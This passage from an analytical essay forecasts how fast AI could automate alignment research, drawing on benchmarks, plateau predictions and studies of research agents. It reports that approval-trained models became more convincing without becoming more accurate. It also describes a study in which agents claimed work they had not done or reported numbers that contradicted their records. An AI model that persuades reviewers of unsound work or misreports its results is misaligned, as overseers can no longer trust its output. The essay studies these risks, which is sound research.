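Other evidence suggests that skill transfers only partly. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found faster progress mainly in mathematics and programming, and warns that work that is harder to verify may not have sped up in the same way. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the length of tasks AI can complete according to benchmark trends with the lengths OpenAI and Google measured on internal work. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark-based lengths were 33 and 41 times as long. Part of that difference comes from Naam's extrapolation, but OpenAI also says its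 models do worse on tasks from its employees than on METR's original suite.

In an online discussion of *TASTE*, one of the benchmark's creators doubted that training models on one hard-to-verify kind of research judgement would improve other kinds much. They reasoned that if such transfer were easy, models would already be much stronger.

The system could also appear to improve when it doesn't, which is a more serious danger than slow transfer. Suppose that developers train it on reviewers' approval, and that reviewers accept 70% of sound arguments but 80% of unsound ones written to convince. In the threshold formula for noisy checkers, J would then be −0.1, so training would favour the unsound arguments.

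Jiaxin Wen and colleagues observed something similar in 2024. They trained models on human approval and then gave people three to ten minutes to check the models' answers. The training made the models more convincing but not more accurate. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24 percentage points on questions about a text and by 18 on programming problems. The time limit probably made the effect larger, but safety researchers also have limited time, and their questions are harder.

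Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), argue that automated research could produce convincing but badly misleading safety assessments even if no system is trying to deceive anyone. They criticise a plan in which agents take over more and more of the research and get primary responsibility once they outperform people at all the relevant tasks. Developers may be unable to tell when agents outperform people at tasks that people can't score reliably.

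A commenter on *Can we safely automate alignment research?* suggests that alignment may be inherently harder to automate than research that makes AI more capable. Greater capability eventually shows up in measures such as revenue, and researchers can try again after a failure. Alignment relies on fallible human judgement, and some failures may be permanent. This argument is weaker for the parts of alignment that have tests, such as fixing a known kind of deception in a small model.

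Researchers can check whether a system is learning to persuade reviewers by planting known flaws in pieces of research and measuring whether reviewers approve the flawed work more often as the system is trained. This gives a partial score to a skill that otherwise has none, but it covers only the kinds of flaw that somebody has thought to plant.

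## How much should past stalls slow a forecast?

Judging research ideas and weighing arguments have little reliable feedback, and AI was still behind experts at both in 2026. A forecaster might therefore expect AI to stay near expert level at these skills for years. Past stalls support that forecast more strongly if they are typical and if similar predictions have proved right.

### Why the known stalls are a biased sample

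People are more likely to remember a field if AI stalled in it. Suppose that 20 of 100 fields stalled for years, and that writers on AI mention all of those but only a quarter of the other 80. Readers would hear about 20 fields that stalled and 20 that didn't, and conclude that half of all fields stall. Ott and colleagues sorted a less selective sample of 1,079 score curves, of which about 35% rose early and then flattened. Even that figure includes tests that models had maxed out.

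Long stalls are also easier to notice than short ones. If half of all stalls last two years and half last ten, the average is six years. But at any given moment, about 83% of the stalls in progress are ten-year ones, because each lasts five times as long.

Measuring a stall in calendar years can mislead too, because researchers may leave a field once someone has declared parity. Suppose the number of teams falls from 50 to 10 and progress depends on how many are working. Ten years of nearly flat scores would then represent only two years of work at the earlier rate. Nobody seems to have measured how much effort falls after a parity claim, so the size of this correction is a guess.

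Finally, a score can flatten while skill keeps rising. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* compares fields by time horizon, the length of task that an AI model completes half the time. In the paper's statistical model, doubling the horizon multiplies the odds of success on a given task by about 1.8. A system that starts at 50% would score 65%, 77%, 86%, 92% and 95% after successive doublings. After those five doublings, its horizon is 32 times as long, but the last one added only about four points to its score.

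There is also an opposite bias. METR warns that researchers may build benchmarks mostly in fields where they expect progress soon, and that tasks that are easy to score are also easy to train on. Researchers rarely have a progress curve for skills that are hard to score. Several of the skills that alignment research needs are hard to score, so fast growth on benchmarks may be weak evidence of progress in them.

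### What forecasters expected, and what happened

Predictions of a plateau are hard to grade because few include a date or a score. In October 2023, Bill Gates told the German newspaper Handelsblatt that there were many reasons to think GPT technology had reached a plateau, though he said he might be wrong. He was wrong about mathematics and programming, where most of the improvement came later. In November 2024, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, had levelled off. That may have been right, but reinforcement learning was already producing large gains, so a stall in one method need not stop the field.

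Numerical forecasts are easier to check. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of results:

| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming), end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
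| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined yearly revenue, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024) | September 2026 |

Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most. AI researchers did somewhat better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd estimates that what the leaders promised in six months usually took six to 18 months. When the former Google chief Eric Schmidt predicted the mathematical breakthroughs in July 2025, the AI critic Gary Marcus called the prediction "pure fantasy".

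Todd's own errors had two main causes. In early 2025, it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so Todd's forecasts often fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. Todd also underestimated small gains at the bottom of a scale. Going from 2% to 4% can take about as much improvement as going from 10% to 20%, for the same reason that gains look small near the top.

The record is strong evidence against a general plateau. But three of the five measures are tests with checkable answers, and proofs can also be checked, so the record provides little evidence about judgement. Some cautious forecasts were also right. Most forecasters expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now, and there has been none.

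AI progress has also been slower than one very fast forecast predicted. AI 2027, a scenario published in April 2025, describes AI taking over AI research within about two years. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who helped write it, found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that progress on its numerical measures was at about 65% of the predicted pace. By July 2026, more data had raised their estimate to about 75%. At that pace, a development expected after two years would take two years and eight months, which is a delay but not a stall.

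### A slow field can look like a stalled one

METR's July 2025 comparison suggests that fields differ more in how fast AI improves than in whether it improves. In software, mathematics and science questions, models had time horizons of roughly one to three hours, which doubled every two to six months. When models had to operate a computer by looking at its screen, their horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew about as fast. Tesla's self-driving software improved much more slowly, doubling about every 20 months. METR found no field in which growth was clearly slower than exponential.

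A skill that doubles every four months grows 512-fold in three years, while one that doubles every 20 months grows about 3.5-fold and might look stalled by comparison. To close a 100-fold gap, the faster skill needs a little over two years and the slower one about 11.

Many of METR's task lengths are estimates, and some growth rates come from a single benchmark. The comparison also leaves out some kinds of work, including most of what managers and nurses do. METR notes that the date when AI can automate its own research depends on the last skills to be automated, which may be the ones without a benchmark.

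### Forethought: better data is harder to find above human level

If human examples run out, progress might slow even in fields that have so far moved fast. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of advanced AI, considers this possibility in *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026). The paper discusses how it would affect a "software intelligence explosion", in which AI systems improve AI software faster and faster while computing power stays roughly constant.

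Developers now improve their training data partly by extracting what people already know. They filter out bad text, pay specialists to record how they work, and build training tasks from existing software. Forethought calls the best data they can get this way the "human-quality ceiling". To go beyond it, AI has to produce better examples itself, either by thinking about a problem for a long time and training on the result, or by creating harder tasks whose answers it can check.

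Forethought expects poorer data to slow progress but not to stop it from accelerating. Suppose AI would otherwise take four months to go from human level to somewhat above it, then one month to reach superintelligence. If poorer data makes each step take 50% longer, the first takes six months and the second takes one and a half months, which is still a quarter as long.

AI would also have less training data about the techniques it invents. Today's models learned current methods from millions of human-written explanations and programs, but no comparable body of writing will exist for a method that AI has just discovered. Because models need far more examples than people do, they might for a time be worse than humans at using their own inventions. Forethought would be surprised if all these problems together more than doubled the length of the explosion.

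The argument depends on poor data slowing every step by about the same factor. Suppose each step would take r times as long as the previous one without this slowdown, and the slowdown grows by a factor of g per step. Each step then actually takes r × g times as long as the one before, so progress accelerates only if r × g is below 1. In Forethought's example, r is 0.25, so g would have to reach 4 to end the acceleration. If r is 0.8, a g of 1.25 is enough. The slowdown could grow like this if work becomes harder to check as it rises further above human level. Forethought answers that checking a solution is usually easier than finding it, which is plausible for programs but much less certain for safety arguments.

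A commenter on Forethought's article argues that research taste goes out of date as a field moves on, so AI may have to learn from about as few examples as people do before its progress can accelerate.

Forethought also concedes that a lack of data could significantly delay the automation of AI research. Records of good research judgement are scarce, unlike code, and what models learn through reinforcement learning still transfers only partly to other tasks. Forethought's optimism is therefore about what happens after AI has matched human researchers, whereas a stall in research judgement would come before that.

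### Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan: a widening gap

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect capabilities to keep improving quickly but see a "growing chasm" between tasks that are easy to verify and open-ended ones. Their main evidence is a study they wrote with others, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), which gave an agent built on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions of two unpublished conference papers. The agent had six days and $3,000 of model use for each paper, plus computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote the papers then reviewed what the agent had written.

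Human reviewers scored the agent's papers 2 out of 6 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agent had done all the engineering without help, but it tested its ideas on small or artificial datasets, abandoned its most ambitious goals within ten hours, and finished with more than half of its model budget unspent. AI reviewers pointed out many of the same flaws and never recommended acceptance across dozens of revisions. The agent mostly responded by adding caveats. A second system, built on GPT-5.6 Sol, repeated nearly all of these failures on one of the questions, so the software around the first model was probably not the main cause.

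Two papers are a tiny sample, and the reviewers, who had already answered the questions in their own way, knew that AI had written the submissions. But larger tests support the result. In *Into the Unknown* (Welleck, 2026), scientists at US national laboratories supplied unpublished ideas for follow-up research and listed what a good paper would have to do. Nine agents wrote 15 papers each, and none of the 135 met every condition. That is a strict standard, but 114 papers also failed an integrity check, most often because they claimed work the agent had not done or gave numbers that contradicted its records.

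*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) also answers no, based on early evidence from another test. Torres (2026), in *No. 036*, summarises a study of 936 agents at 35 laboratories with more mixed results. Raters who did not know which papers were AI-written scored the agents' work above recent human papers on rigour, but below them on novelty and significance.

These studies show a gap but not whether it is growing, because each measured open-ended research at only one time. A growing gap would not necessarily mean that the slower skill had stalled. If one skill doubles every four months and another every 12, after two years the first has grown 64-fold and the second fourfold, so the ratio between them has grown 16-fold. METR's ratings of AI-designed evaluations rose over the past year, which suggests slow progress rather than a stall.

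AI might also speed up research without being able to run a whole project. METR's study of Anthropic estimates that capabilities are now advancing about twice as fast as they did before October 2025, with a range from 1.3 to three times (summarised in Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). METR attributes most of this acceleration to AI and saw no bottleneck that would prevent more. But according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and much of it could plausibly be interpreted in several ways. Outsiders therefore cannot check the estimate properly.

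In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Narayanan says that either significant transfer of skill from games to more open-ended tasks or truly convincing simulations would count against such a limit.

### Kosoy: human-level imitators would not stay at human level for long

If imitation stalls at human level, AI could do many human jobs, but more imitation would not make it smarter. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of AI alignment, calls this an "imitation plateau" and agreed in an online discussion that it could be short. Training a model takes far more computing power than running it, so a company that could train a human-level imitator could probably run it much faster than a person thinks. Such imitators could then speed up research, including the search for a better kind of AI.

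Kosoy's correspondent proposed a quicker way out, called amplification. An imitator could work on a problem for a long time and write down every step of its reasoning. Developers could then train the next model on these records, which show far more reasoning than ordinary human writing does.

Copies and speed help most when something outside the system can pick out the right answer. On questions of judgement, copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. If the errors of any two copies have a correlation of ρ, averaging n copies is worth as much as averaging this many independent judges:

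n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If the judgements of an AI's copies have a correlation of 0.3, a thousand copies are equivalent to about 3.3 independent judges, and a million copies add almost nothing. So a plateau might end quickly in research that experiments can test, but last in work that depends on judgement.

Kosoy also gave reasons why the plateau could last. There may be enough data to imitate an average person but too little to imitate excellent AI researchers, because there are so few of them. Imitating long stretches of coherent thought may also take much more data than imitating short ones. Training on an amplified system's reasoning could fail if that reasoning is too complex for the new model to learn.

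### A worked forecast: choosing research projects

One example is a forecast of how long it might take before someone can show that AI chooses alignment research projects better than an experienced researcher. All the numbers are illustrative, though the shortest and longest doubling times match rates that METR measured in other fields.

Suppose that AI can now match researchers at choices that affect a day's work, and that a typical project takes 64 working days, or about three months. AI then needs six doublings. The wait until someone can demonstrate its superiority is:

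T = 6 × d × k + L × m

Here d is the doubling time, k adjusts for effort, L is the time a test takes, and m adjusts for how much the judges' errors overlap. In the central case, d is nine months, L is two years, and k and m are both 1. The skill then takes four and a half years to develop and the test takes two more, for a total of six and a half years.

The available feedback is slow and incomplete. d might be four months, as in software, if skill carries over from work with better feedback, or 20 months, as in Tesla's self-driving, if it doesn't.

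**How correlated are the judges' errors?** Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments in which NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the variation in scores was subjective. If the other half reflects views that reviewers share, two reviewers' scores correlate at about 0.5. The scores of a system that learned the average opinion perfectly would then correlate with papers' real quality about 1.4 times as strongly as one reviewer's scores do. If two reviewers' scores correlated at 0.8, that ratio would be only about 1.1. In both cases, the system would still favor whatever is fashionable among reviewers.

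Expert ratings can't show that AI picks projects better than researchers do, so someone would have to carry out both projects in many pairs and compare the results. If AI picks the more successful project in 70% of pairs and researchers do so in 60%, it takes about 170 pairs to establish the difference. If the judges' shared errors reduce AI's figure to 65%, it takes about 720. The projects might take agents six months and people four years.

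AI companies have a strong interest in automating research, and their effort could speed up progress. But they may also concentrate on work that can be scored quickly, which would slow it down.

The table changes one answer at a time and leaves the others at their central values.

| Question | Favourable | Unfavourable | Illustrative wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback | Skill doubles in 4 months | Skill doubles in 20 months | 4 to 12 years |
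| Effort | Skill takes 0.7 times as long | Skill takes 1.5 times as long | 5.2 to 8.8 years |
| Test | Results in 6 months | Results in 4 years | 5 to 8.5 years |
| Judges' errors | Little overlap, so the test takes half as long | Much overlap, so the test takes twice as long | 5.5 to 8.5 years |

Feedback affects the forecast most. The wait is four years if skill carries over from checkable work and 12 years if it doesn't. Changing one of the other answers puts the first figure between two and a half and six years, and the second between nine and 17. If the skill stopped improving altogether, the formula would give no date, so a forecaster should also leave some probability for that possibility.

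Past stalls affect this forecast mainly by changing how likely the slow case seems. Someone who believes that half of all fields stall might give the slow case a 50% chance, for an average wait of eight years. Someone who corrects for selective memory and puts the chance at 20% gets an average of 5.6 years. In this example, selective memory adds 2.4 years to the forecast.

Measuring the skill itself would soon be more informative than the history of other fields. In one year, AI would go from choices about one day's work to choices about eight days' work if the doubling time were four months, but only to choices about a day and a half's work if it were 20 months. Even in the faster case, AI would have the skill after two years and the test would take another two, so developers might have to decide how far to rely on its judgement before anyone could show that it was better than theirs.
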